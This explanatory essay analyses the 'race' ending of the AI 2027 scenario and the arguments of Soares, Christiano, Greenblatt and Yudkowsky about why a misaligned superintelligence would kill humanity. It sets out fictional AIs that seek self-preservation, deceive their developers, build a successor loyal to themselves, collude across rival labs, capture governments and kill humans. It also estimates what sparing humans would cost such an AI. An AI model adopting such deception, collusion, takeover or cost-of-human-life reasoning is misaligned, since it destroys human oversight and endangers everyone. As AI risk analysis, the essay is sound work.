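# Extinction or Preservation of Humans in the AI 2027 Race Ending

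## What happens to humans in the race ending

*AI 2027* is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, published it online on 3 April 2025. It follows AI systems, mostly month by month, from clumsy assistants in 2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story then continues to 2035.

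Five people wrote *AI 2027*. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, these four take responsibility for the content and thank the blogger Scott Alexander for rewriting it in an engaging style. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe their method as repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at any particular ending.

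AI 2027 has two endings, which share a single story until the autumn of 2027. The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI industry. Researchers at OpenBrain find signs that their newest system is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a weaker, safer system, and a small group of humans stays in charge of the AI. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the new system, and everyone dies in 2030.

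The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. Lifland gave another reason for adding it in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, saying that readers might have thought the team more confident than it was if there had been only one ending.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. In the team's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments step in. The team has also published an update towards shorter timelines, which *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) discusses. This section uses AI 2027's original dates because what an AI would do with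 people after winning hardly depends on the year in which it wins.

### Three AIs and what they want

In September 2027, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed. OpenBrain has a document, the Spec, that describes how its models should behave, and a small part of the training focuses on honesty. But most of the training rewards success at hard tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the process cannot distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest. As a result, Agent-4 develops whatever values score best in training.

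Agent-4's values do not add up to a single goal. It has drives to write code that works, spot problems quickly and use computing power efficiently. It also has less obvious drives, such as gaining knowledge and power, which training kept reinforcing because they helped with everything else. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* summarizes the mixture as "Keep doing AI R&D, keep growing in knowledge and understanding and influence," along with avoiding shutdown. The drive to survive belongs to the whole collective of copies. An individual copy does not mind being switched off, since that happens all the time in ordinary research.

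Nothing on the list is about harming people. There is no hatred of humanity in Agent-4 and no goal of killing anyone. There is also next to no concern for what humans want, which the authors compare to the concern most humans have for the preferences of insects. (They say they are unsure about this.)

OpenBrain's leaders assign Agent-4 to design its successor, Agent-5, and expect Agent-5 to follow the Spec. Agent-4 intends to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead. It would like to pass on its own values, but it does not know which of its many drives are its real goals and which are habits it would disown on reflection. It postpones that question and builds Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is to gather power and resources and remove threats, so that the Agent-4 collective can later grow and flourish in whatever way it settles on.

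Agent-4 and Agent-5 therefore have different goals. In *Footnotes* to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland stress that Agent-4 is still a confusing mess of drives, heuristics and ideals, with a lot of soul-searching left to do. Agent-5 is focused and ruthless, but it works for Agent-4, which has not yet settled on its goals.

The AI built by DeepCent, China's leading company, is also misaligned. In early 2028 it recognizes what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same given the chance. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. In 2029 they turn this agreement into a new system, Consensus-1, which replaces both of them and serves a compromise between their goals.

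Consensus-1's goals therefore come from the drives that training left in Agent-4, passed on through Agent-5, and from whatever the Chinese side wants. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not work out the Chinese side's goals because they did not seem important. They probably don't matter to the plot, but they could matter to the fate of humans, since if either party to the compromise had cared about people, it might have bargained for them. The story assumes that neither did.

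### From lost control to an empty Earth

OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. By December it is advising members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future, and on the podcast Lifland put the point of no return at the end of 2027.

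The word "takeover" is slightly awkward here because it usually means misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power over the world. AI 2027 gives the title "Takeover" to its chapter on 2030, the year the AIs kill humans, but humans lose the power to stop them about two and a half years before that.

In between, AI-run factories, mines and power plants expand quickly. During 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs persuade Beijing of the same about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones, where an AI does the planning and the usual regulations do not apply. Some of the new factories make weapons and consumer goods, but most of the capacity goes toward further expansion. By the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month. People are still useful at this stage. Agent-5 directs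 human construction workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, and the robot economy grows faster because it can buy from the human one.

By 2029 both countries are bristling with weapons, and the superintelligences propose a way out. Each nation will retire its AI in favour of a common successor that wants the success of America, China and everyone else. International monitors watch as the United States replaces all the chips running Agent-5, and China does the same on its side. The successor is Consensus-1. The agreement is a genuine compromise, only the parties to it are the two AIs, and the promise to humanity is a sham. (Lifland, retelling the plot from memory on AXRP, placed this deal in 2028; in the text it belongs to 2029.)

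For most people, this is the best period in history. Most diseases are curable, poverty ends, and everyone who wants it has a luxurious basic income and "hyper-entertainment". Leaders and managers keep up a charade of doing their jobs. People understand that they are obsolete and have little left to sell to the robot economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of finding old, unused equipment and taking it to a collection site for scrap. People also understand that the AIs could overpower them at any moment, but they grow more trusting with each week that this doesn't happen.

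AI 2027 has the AI wait because it cares far more about reliability than speed. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly have attempted an open coup, but humans still had a lead in physical capabilities and access to nuclear weapons, so a premature move might have let them stop it for good. Starting on space a few years late, by comparison, gives up only a tiny fraction of the matter and energy an Earth-born civilization could ever reach. Lifland repeated the point on the podcast and added that the AI wants to be very sure it can survive without human help. He also admitted that the team had not thought much about the exact timing, so the two-year wait probably doesn't reflect a precise calculation.

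The zones are overcrowded by late 2029, and new ones open around the world. By early 2030 the robots have filled the old and new zones and large parts of the ocean, leaving only the land under human control. Consensus-1 has little trouble getting permission to expand there because it captured governments and media long ago.

For about three months, the AI builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then, in mid-2030, it decides the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle. It releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the few who are left, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies.

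By 2035 the robots have expanded into the rest of the solar system, launching trillions of tons of planetary material into space and turning it into rings of satellites around the sun. Earth has been arranged to please Agent-4, with datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders doing enormously successful research. A memory bank holds the genomes of animals and plants, including humans, along with brain scans where those make sense. Human-like creatures sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at readouts of the work and excitedly approving of it.

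### Extinct, powerless, stored or replaced

Descriptions of what happens to humans in the race ending vary, which can leave the outcome unclear. In the race section of the AI Futures Project's *Summary*, the AI kills "all humans", while the list of takeaways on the same page uses the milder phrase "human disempowerment". On the podcast, Lifland spoke of a weapon that kills most or almost all people. There are at least four different outcomes to consider, each with its own arguments for and against.

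Humans go extinct in the race ending, meaning that every living human dies. The biological weapon alone might have left some people alive, but drones kill the survivors. AI 2027 describes no reservation, colony or zoo in which Consensus-1 keeps a human population alive.

Disempowerment means that people are alive but have no say over the future. This happens in the race ending, but only from about the start of 2028 until mid-2030. Life in that period is comfortable, even lavish, and many people might not notice that they have lost their say. Continued disempowerment was the obvious alternative to killing people. Humans could have survived if Consensus-1 had kept conditions roughly as they were in 2029, perhaps on much less land, without handing back any power or adopting human values.

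A brain scan stores data from which a person might one day be run as software or revived in some other way. Consensus-1 keeps its scans for "future study or revival", but AI 2027 describes no revival up to 2035. A person who exists only as a file in a memory bank is not living a life. Whether that person is dead depends on what one thinks a person is and on whether anyone ever uses the file. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark in a footnote that arguably only a few people really died, and then repeat the word "arguably". Other writers also disagree about whether copied or revived people would count as survivors, so two people can give different odds of extinction while expecting the same events.

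The human-like creatures in the offices are bioengineered replacements for humans, not survivors that the AI spared. They appear only in the description of the world of 2035, and AI 2027 mentions no living human from whom they descend. Their existence shows that Consensus-1 has some use for things that are like people, but creating them did not save anyone who was alive in 2030.

Some of these outcomes can occur together. In 2035 humanity is extinct, its brain scans are in storage, and something human-like has taken its place. Disempowerment is the only one of the four that requires living humans, and everyone is in that condition until mid-2030.

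By then Consensus-1 had no rival and faced no serious resistance. It had been keeping billions of people in luxury while its factories multiplied, and it was about to expand into the rest of the solar system. It already had total power, so the need to take power does not explain why it killed the humans rather than sparing them.

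## Why Consensus-1 kills the humans

The AI Futures Project gives the motive for the killing in half a sentence. After building around people for about three months, Consensus-1 "finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment." The text never spells out what they were impeding, so the reasoning has to come from the surrounding story. It seems to run like this:

1. Consensus-1 wants to grow and to do research, since those are the drives it serves on Agent-4's behalf.
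2. By early 2030 its economy has filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean.
3. The only places left to expand into are the areas that humans control.
4. The people in those areas get in the way of the expansion.
5. Nobody can stop Consensus-1 from getting rid of them.

So it gets rid of them.

The general argument is older than AI 2027. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps arguments about AI risk, traces it through 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. The argument is that a misaligned AI takes up subgoals such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, and most possible goals have no place for humans, so the AI overrides or displaces them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a point at which the AI chooses to "divert resources away from human use." AI 2027 adds dates and places to this argument, which makes the steps easier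 to check.

The story directly supports the premise about growth. While designing its successor, Agent-4 thinks about how much it could learn and research if it directed the whole world's industrial and scientific resources, and that drive has no obvious stopping point.

The robot economy doubles in less than a year, and at that pace it soon runs out of room. Oceans cover about 70% of the planet, so once machines have covered half of the ocean, all the land on Earth would provide room for less than one more doubling. Taking every town and field would therefore give Consensus-1 only some months of extra growth before it had to leave the planet anyway.

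The claim that only human areas remain has a weakness, because it is true only of the Earth's surface. The factories of 2029 were already preparing for space. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that if Earth were special to Agent-4, it could be preserved, and the AI could take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. Human land is therefore only the nearest place left to expand into, and going around it would slow the AI down.

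The claim that nobody can stop Consensus-1 is much harder to dispute. It has captured the governments and the media. The 2028 arms buildup produced interceptors for nuclear missiles, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of ideas for the buildup includes undersea drones that track nuclear submarines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) criticizes the scenario as unrealistically smooth, because the real world brings chip tariffs, wars and sudden regulation. But such shocks would mainly delay the arrival of superintelligence, and would do little to stop an AI that already runs both superpowers' armed forces.

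Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. When a village stands where a government wants a reservoir, the government usually moves the villagers. To conclude that Consensus-1 kills people who are in its way, the argument also needs the premise that it cares less about their lives than about avoiding the trouble of moving them. AI 2027 supplies this premise much earlier, when it describes Agent-4 as caring almost nothing about what humans want. Whether a real AI would be so indifferent is a separate dispute.

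### What the humans were impeding

"Impediment" is a puzzling word here because Consensus-1 already has permission to expand into human areas, and people are not blocking the factories through courts, parliaments or protests. It could still refer to the land people take up, their need for a clean environment, or some remaining danger they pose.

The simplest reading is that Consensus-1 kills the humans because it needs their land. It starts with prairies and icecaps, where few people live, and may have used up the easy sites after about three months. (Prairies also grow much of the world's grain, and it is unclear how people keep eating that summer.) The next factory then has to go where a town is. With permission, the AI could rehouse the townspeople, but it would have to feed them, supply them and keep its machines from hurting them. It could easily do this, since it has been keeping billions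 of people in luxury, but it would be a chore to repeat for every town.

Pollution is a bigger problem. AI 2027 says the robot economy "is growing too fast to avoid pollution," which would have sparked resistance at an earlier stage. Moving a village does not solve this, because people living in the open need breathable air, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures, and those needs restrict every factory on the planet, however remote. To keep people alive, Consensus-1 would have to slow down, clean up, or put everyone in sealed shelters. On this reading, pollution from the expansion would have killed most people anyway, only more slowly than Consensus-1 did.

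Some evidence also supports the reading that Consensus-1 kills people because they are a threat. Removing threats was part of Agent-5's purpose, and Consensus-1 continues that work. AI 2027's chapter on 2029 also refers to what Consensus-1 is waiting to do as "its betrayal," which suggests that it planned well in advance to kill people, or at least to turn on them. In the chapter on 2030, however, the AI builds around people for a while and "eventually" finds them too much trouble, as if it might have left them alone had there been more room.

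These two accounts don't fit together well. If Consensus-1 had always meant to remove a threat, the three months of building around people need explaining, and "impediment" is a mild word for an enemy. If it was reacting to a lack of space, there was no particular betrayal to wait for. The chapter on 2030 probably deserves more weight because it is the one that gives a reason for the killing, and it points to land and pollution. But AI 2027 may include both motives without deciding between them.

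### Soares's argument from indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI that cared nothing for humans would kill them, even if it had no wish to. He was answering people who expect an indifferent AI to leave humans alone, as a hiker might an anthill. He assumed complete indifference, and when commenters objected that an AI might care a little, he replied that this was a separate question.

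Soares starts from a remark about AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else." Living things also contain energy. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warned that he hadn't checked the calculation in years. The extra energy would let the AI think, design and launch its space probes a little sooner. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach, so an earlier launch would let the AI reach more of them. The Sun has vastly more energy, but an indifferent AI can use both, so harvesting the biosphere is worthwhile if it yields more energy than it takes.

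The energy stored in living things explains very little of the extinction in AI 2027. If Soares's figure is right, ten days of sunlight deliver as much energy as the plants and animals on the same spot contain, so a solar panel there would match them within weeks and then keep producing for years. Consensus-1 puts solar panels on the prairies and never burns forests or bodies for fuel. By 2035, stored genomes and brain scans are the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era," which implies that wild animals and plants have disappeared along with people. They seem to have disappeared because they occupied land the AI wanted to build on.

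Soares's next reason is that an advanced AI might take the Sun apart or surround it with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of its light. Earth would then freeze, and everyone would die even if the AI never attacked them. Consensus-1 puts rings of satellites around the Sun by 2035, but the humans die in mid-2030, so the loss of sunlight can't be what killed them. However, if Consensus-1 had spared people in 2030, it would have had to decide within a few years whether to leave them enough light.

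Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in reply to Soares's post that rapid industrialization wrecking the Earth's climate was a much more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. AI 2027 is closer to Christiano's view, since the pollution comes first in its scenario.

Soares considered his case complete at that stage, but he added that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a match for the first even if humans alone were not. He thought it would be easier to take people apart than to secure everything the AI owns against whatever they built. In a footnote he considered watching everyone closely enough to catch such a project, but rejected the idea because clever people would keep trying to get around the surveillance.

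This is probably the strongest of his reasons in general, but the facts of AI 2027 weaken it badly. Kokotajlo discussed the prospects for a rival AI in a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a post about criticisms by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Kokotajlo said that in the race ending, humanity never works out how to make AIs loyal to anyone. Academics or minor companies might eventually discover how to align a human-level AI, but by 2028 that would be "too little, too late," and OpenBrain or Agent-5 might well sabotage the work with regulation and distractions.

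Any new superintelligence with different goals could be a problem for Consensus-1, whether or not it was loyal to humans. But training one takes a great many chips, and the chips in both countries have been running Consensus-1 since the 2029 deal. AI 2027 explains that a deal of this type is protected because, once most of a country's infrastructure runs the new system, that infrastructure is used to find any hidden datacenters. So Consensus-1 already has much of the surveillance that Soares thought would be harder than killing everyone. A commenter under his post argued that even several superintelligent police officers for every human would take few resources compared with keeping that human alive.

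Soares also answered the objection that humans don't kill all the cows. He said that people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. He added that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining ones are there because some people like them. He expected a capable AI to stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

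This describes the economy of AI 2027 quite well. Early on, the robot economy depends on human supplies and has plenty of old human equipment to cannibalize. Later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland note, it makes more of its own goods and needs more than humans can provide. By 2030 people are roughly in the position of horses in the age of the car. But their lack of usefulness doesn't explain why Consensus-1 killed them. Many horses disappeared because nobody bred replacements, and Consensus-1 could have waited out a similarly slow decline in humans instead of killing everyone within hours.

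### Three ways to die in a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has sorted the ways in which a takeover could kill people by cause. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, contains three main causes:

- **Power.** Killing people may help an AI take over or keep control afterwards. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many people.
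- **Expansion.** The AI's industry may kill people as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans, taking the biosphere apart for material, or killing humans "to the extent they mildly get in the way."
- **An active wish.** The AI may want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to death, such as changing their minds beyond recognition without their consent.

The race ending belongs mainly under expansion. AI 2027's own explanation is close to "mildly get in the way." Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if AIs hold effectively all power and have no motive to keep humans alive, he expects everyone to die, most likely from the expansion. He disagrees about how often AIs would lack that motive.

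An active wish to kill humans is hard to rule out. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could end up with odd preferences about humans because humans feature so heavily in its training. The human-like creatures of 2035, which exist to approve of the AI's work, are evidence that Agent-4 has at least one such preference. An AI that wanted an enthusiastic audience might regard real people as a poor one. But AI 2027 doesn't connect the creatures to the decision to kill, and the only reason it gives for that decision is that people were in the way. Greenblatt also thinks such motives are unlikely to be a large factor, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people currently alive.

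The remaining explanation, which many readers probably assume, is that killing the humans helps the AI take power. Greenblatt argued against this in an exchange with readers of his notes, using AI 2027 as an example. He said that killing the humans at the end made almost no difference to the AI's chances of taking over, and that mass killing at any earlier point would have hurt those chances. It would have made events less predictable and given people a reason to respond forcefully, when the AI could have just kept building up power. He compared this with human coups, which he said are surprisingly bloodless, often because bloodshed doesn't help the plotters.

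His readers were not convinced. One replied that coup leaders hold back because they want subjects to rule and trading partners who won't impose sanctions, and that an AI with its own robots needs neither. Another argued that once there are enough robots, killing people simplifies every later stage of the AI's plan, because it no longer has to allow for missile launches, sabotage or a competing AI. Killing nearly everyone also ends the otherwise open-ended job of managing an opponent who thinks and adapts.

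The reply is convincing for an AI that is only slightly ahead of humanity, but much less so for Consensus-1 in 2030, which advises every government, runs the armies and has faced no serious opposition for a year. Greenblatt also questioned how much each additional death helps, since killing 90% of people may not improve an AI's odds much over killing 30%. Consensus-1 hunts down people in bunkers, who are unlikely to have been delaying construction, so this detail fits removing an adversary better than clearing land.

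Consensus-1's obsession with reliability could support the power explanation. If an AI will wait two years to reduce a small risk, it might also kill everyone to remove a tiny one, given that the whole future is at stake. Christiano answered that a moderately advanced civilization could make the danger from humans negligible while giving up very little. If so, the defence works only if the AI would rather kill people than make that small sacrifice.

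The expansion explanation depends on the same comparison. The AI waited through 2028 and 2029 because delay did so little harm to its goals. It could presumably have slowed its factories for another year while it built shelters for the humans, yet it tolerated them for only three months. Waiting before 2030 had made the AI safer, which it values highly, but waiting in 2030 would have saved only human lives. If those lives are worth nothing to the AI, even a nearly harmless delay is a waste. The humans therefore had to be only slightly more trouble than Consensus-1 thought they were worth for it to kill them.

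### The war that doesn't happen

In his reply to Soares, Christiano listed three causes of death that he considered more likely than an AI that "literally doesn't care at all" killing people incidentally for their resources. The first was conflict between powerful AIs, which he thought was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

The argument depends on the difference between total resources and one party's share of them. If a single AI controls everything, finishing its expansion a few days sooner gains it almost nothing in the long run. If two AIs are at war, a lead of a few days may decide which of them gets most of the universe. An AI that stops to move people into shelters may lose to one that builds straight over them. This could happen even if both AIs would rather have kept people alive. Greenblatt makes a similar exception in his notes for AIs that are in an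 industrial race and can't coordinate.

Soares gave this less weight because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would make any fight over resources short. In AI 2027, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart instead avoid a fight by making a deal, which leaves Consensus-1 without a rival on Earth. Consensus-1 also has no reason to hurry because of aliens, since AI 2027 puts the nearest ones more than fifty million light years away. Christiano's explanation would have fitted very well if the deal had collapsed in 2029, when both countries were full of new weapons.

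Christiano's other two causes fit Consensus-1 only in part. One is a weak AI that kills many people during the takeover, perhaps by carrying out threats or because it can't make them harmless any other way. Consensus-1 is far too strong for that. The other is an AI that wants something besides as many resources as possible. His examples are an AI in a hurry to colonize space, one that dislikes humans, and one that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant datacenter.

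The first two don't match an AI that waited for years and felt no hatred, but the datacenter is close to what Earth has become by 2035. If Agent-4 wanted Earth in particular, mining Mercury would have been no substitute, and people would have been in the way. This would make the ending more plausible than the appeal to growth alone does. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't make this argument, though. In their footnote, they treat a special attachment to Earth as a reason for the AI to preserve it.

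Without such an attachment, the race ending rests on indifference, the cause that Christiano ranked below the other three. He was ranking them across all the ways a takeover might go, and indifference is a more plausible cause once a story has ruled out war and weakness. The AI Futures Project has since explored a world where war is harder to rule out. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain enters 2027 with two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. An AI in that position might lose everything by pausing for a few weeks to protect people, whereas Consensus-1 would have lost only those weeks.

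## What it would cost the AI to spare humans

Consensus-1 kills the humans because they are in its way, so it matters how much they hinder it. To spare them, it would have to leave them somewhere to live, let some sunlight reach them, and slow its expansion while it made the arrangements. The space, sunlight and time required can each be roughly estimated.

Every such number is a share of some total, so it depends heavily on which total is used. A tenth of the Earth's land is a large area but a negligible share of a galaxy. Most writers on this question compare what the AI would give up to spare humans with reachable resources, meaning all the matter and energy an Earth-born civilization could ever get to. That comparison seems fair for Agent-4, which has open-ended drives, but may not be for every AI.

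### Land

If Consensus-1 had set aside 1% of the Earth's land for people, or about 1.5 million square kilometres, eight billion people would live there about as densely as Londoners do now. With 10%, they would be about as crowded as the Dutch.

How much the AI would lose by leaving land for humans depends on how fast its economy grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot economy doubles once a year until it runs out of land (AI 2027 contains no such calculation). If it leaves 1% of the land for humans, it reaches its limit log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 doublings sooner, or about 5 days. If it leaves 10%, it reaches the limit 0.152 doublings sooner, or about 55 days. These differences are small because an economy that keeps doubling takes most of its land near the end.

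The economy in the story probably grows faster than this. Kokotajlo and Lifland have growth speed up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. An economy that had doubled every twenty years would then double every seven to eight months. At that pace, leaving humans 1% of the land would set the economy back about three days, and leaving them 10% would set it back about five weeks. The robots can also build on the ocean, and 1% of the land is only about 0.3% of the planet's surface.

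These figures are based on the assumption that the economy continues elsewhere once it runs out of room on Earth. If Consensus-1 had to stay on Earth, reserving 1% of the land for humans would leave it with 1% less land forever. But it was about to spread through the solar system, so a smaller industrial base on Earth would mainly have delayed its departure by a few days or weeks.

The AI doesn't need the Earth for raw material either. Mercury alone weighs about 330 billion billion tons, roughly a hundred million times the few trillion tons that Consensus-1 launches by 2035.

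The calculation leaves out pollution. Dealing with that would slow the AI down by some further amount, however little land people occupy.

### Sunlight

If Consensus-1 kept adding satellites to its rings around the Sun, it would eventually catch most of the light, and people on Earth would need it to leave a gap. Yudkowsky worked out how much sunlight the AI would give up by leaving that gap in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, a little less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky got this figure from an OpenAI model, but it is easy to check by dividing the Earth's radius (6.4 million metres) by its distance from the Sun (150 billion metres), squaring the result and dividing by four.

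The gap would have to move, because the Earth orbits the Sun and collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster. Each collector could turn edge-on while it passes in front of the Earth. A cruder design would keep a whole ring along the Earth's orbit clear all year. The ring would need to be as wide as the Earth appears from the Sun, about 0.005 degrees, and would let through about one part in 25,000 of the sunlight. That is nearly a hundred thousand times as much as the moving gap would let through, but still a very small share of the total.

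Both numbers are calculated as if the Sun were a point. The Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as the Earth, so a gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to be much larger than the Earth to let the whole disc shine through. Collectors further out could catch the light that passed through the gap but missed the Earth. Yudkowsky's half a billionth is therefore the smallest share of sunlight the AI could give up and still leave the Earth with normal daylight.

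Keeping people alive would take only a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculated that 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, which is roughly one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. Growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it, and people also need heat and light. But even if all this took a thousand times as much energy as their bodies use, the total would be under 1% of the Earth's sunlight.

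### Time

A patch of land or some sunlight is worth little to an AI that expects to reach other galaxies. Delay matters more because it postpones everything else. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated how much of the universe becomes unreachable while a civilization waits to set off.

Light leaving the Earth today could eventually reach only places that are now within 16.5 billion light years, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this region shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies.

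At this rate, an AI that waited a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable universe, and one that waited 100 million years would lose about 2%. Ord found that the proportions are much the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. His figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he warns that the limits might not hold if that model is wrong. An AI that never left the solar system would, by coincidence, lose a similar share of the Sun's remaining light. The Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, so each year of waiting would lose about one part in 5 billion.

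In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by something closer to a month than a year. He thought that people with MIRI's views, who expect much more abrupt progress, should expect a delay of only hours or days. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt similarly guessed that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Neither showed a calculation, and Christiano said the length of the delay depends a lot on how the rapid growth unfolds.

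They also guessed at the share of resources involved. Christiano thought an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing humans. Greenblatt put the cost of the delay at well under a billionth. Ord's yearly rate makes it possible to check these guesses:

| Delay | Length | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving 1% of land | 5 days | 3 parts in a trillion |
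| One month | 30 days | 17 parts in a trillion |
| Reserving 10% of land | 55 days | 30 parts in a trillion |
| One year | 365 days | 200 parts in a trillion |
| December 2027 to mid-2030 | 2.5 years | 500 parts in a trillion |

Both guesses hold up. Consensus-1 would lose a billionth only after a five-year delay, and a trillionth after less than two days. There is also plenty of room for error in the length of the delay. If protecting humans halved, for two years, the growth rate of an economy that doubles every year, the economy would end up one year behind, and Consensus-1 would still lose only a fifth of a billionth.

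Even a tiny share of the universe contains many stars, and Ord points out that delay loses thousands of them every second. But leaving humans the entire Sun would mean giving up only one star, about as much as the AI would lose by waiting a thousandth of a second. The Sun matters to the AI mainly at the beginning, as the nearest large source of energy for getting anywhere else.

In the AI 2027 footnote that explains Agent-5's patience, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that starting space colonization a few years later "only shaves off a tiny sliver of the lightcone." The lightcone here is the region that anything leaving Earth could ever reach. At Ord's rate, a three-year delay would reduce that region by about 0.6 billionths.

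Humans would probably have needed about a month, which is a small part of that fraction and too little to deter an AI that valued them even slightly.

### The cost of leaving people dangerous

A patient AI would wait, because by Ord's figures a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the AI's chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion.

The same reasoning can count against sparing humans. At that rate, a month's delay would lose Consensus-1 about one part in 60 billion of what it could otherwise have. A one in 60 billion chance of living humans taking everything away from it would be an equal expected loss, and a one in a billion chance would equal five years of delay. Because Consensus-1 has so much to lose, the remaining danger from humans could easily be a bigger loss than their land, their sunlight and the delay combined.

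Christiano thought a civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to security. Serious trouble is also much less bad than losing everything, so the expected loss would be even smaller. But nobody can really estimate a chance this small, and an AI as cautious as Consensus-1 might not trust its own estimate.

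### An intact Earth, shelters or software

The cost also depends on what the AI preserves. Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes consider three levels.

The option that would take the most resources is an intact Earth, where the AI avoids catastrophic environmental damage and people keep living in the open. Greenblatt thinks this would probably still take less than a billionth of resources. The AI would have to control its pollution, leave the gap in its satellites, and limit the heat from its industry. Extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C, so most industrial growth would soon have to move into space.

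By 2030, Consensus-1 was already losing the option of keeping the Earth as it was. Its factories had filled large parts of the ocean before it entered the human areas, so it would have had to stop expanding earlier or repair a good deal of damage.

The AI could use fewer resources by keeping people alive in shelters. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very small motivation to save humans might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping its humans safe indoors. They would survive but lose nearly everything else. Anyone who claims that sparing humans would take few resources should therefore say which version they mean, since many people would not count life in a sealed shelter on a dead planet as being spared.

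The option that uses the fewest resources is to scan people's brains and run them as software. Greenblatt guesses this might take about a trillionth of available resources, possibly less. At Ord's rate, that is less than two days' delay. People running as software need no breathable air and take up little room, so the AI could build over the rest of the planet at full speed. Greenblatt counts this as survival only for people who agree to it, or who would if they thought it through.

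Even the gap between a billionth and a trillionth matters little to an AI that cares moderately about humans. But it could determine whether an AI that barely cares spares them, since such an AI might set aside resources for software but not for oceans.

### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky's piece on sunlight answers people who want AI built as fast as possible and who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He replied that the businessman Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, but that doesn't mean he will give you $77.18. That sum is the same share of Arnault's fortune as the share of sunlight that a superintelligence that owned the Sun would give up by leaving a gap for the Earth.

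Having plenty of energy does not by itself give an AI a reason to spare humans. An AI that wants energy for its own projects does slightly worse if it leaves a gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach the Earth. If it has no interest in anything on the Earth, nothing makes up for that loss, however small.

A smaller price doesn't make the argument work, because Arnault won't pay even a few dollars if he has no reason to. At Ord's rate, a month's delay is equivalent to about $2.80 of Arnault's fortune, and a year's delay to about $34.

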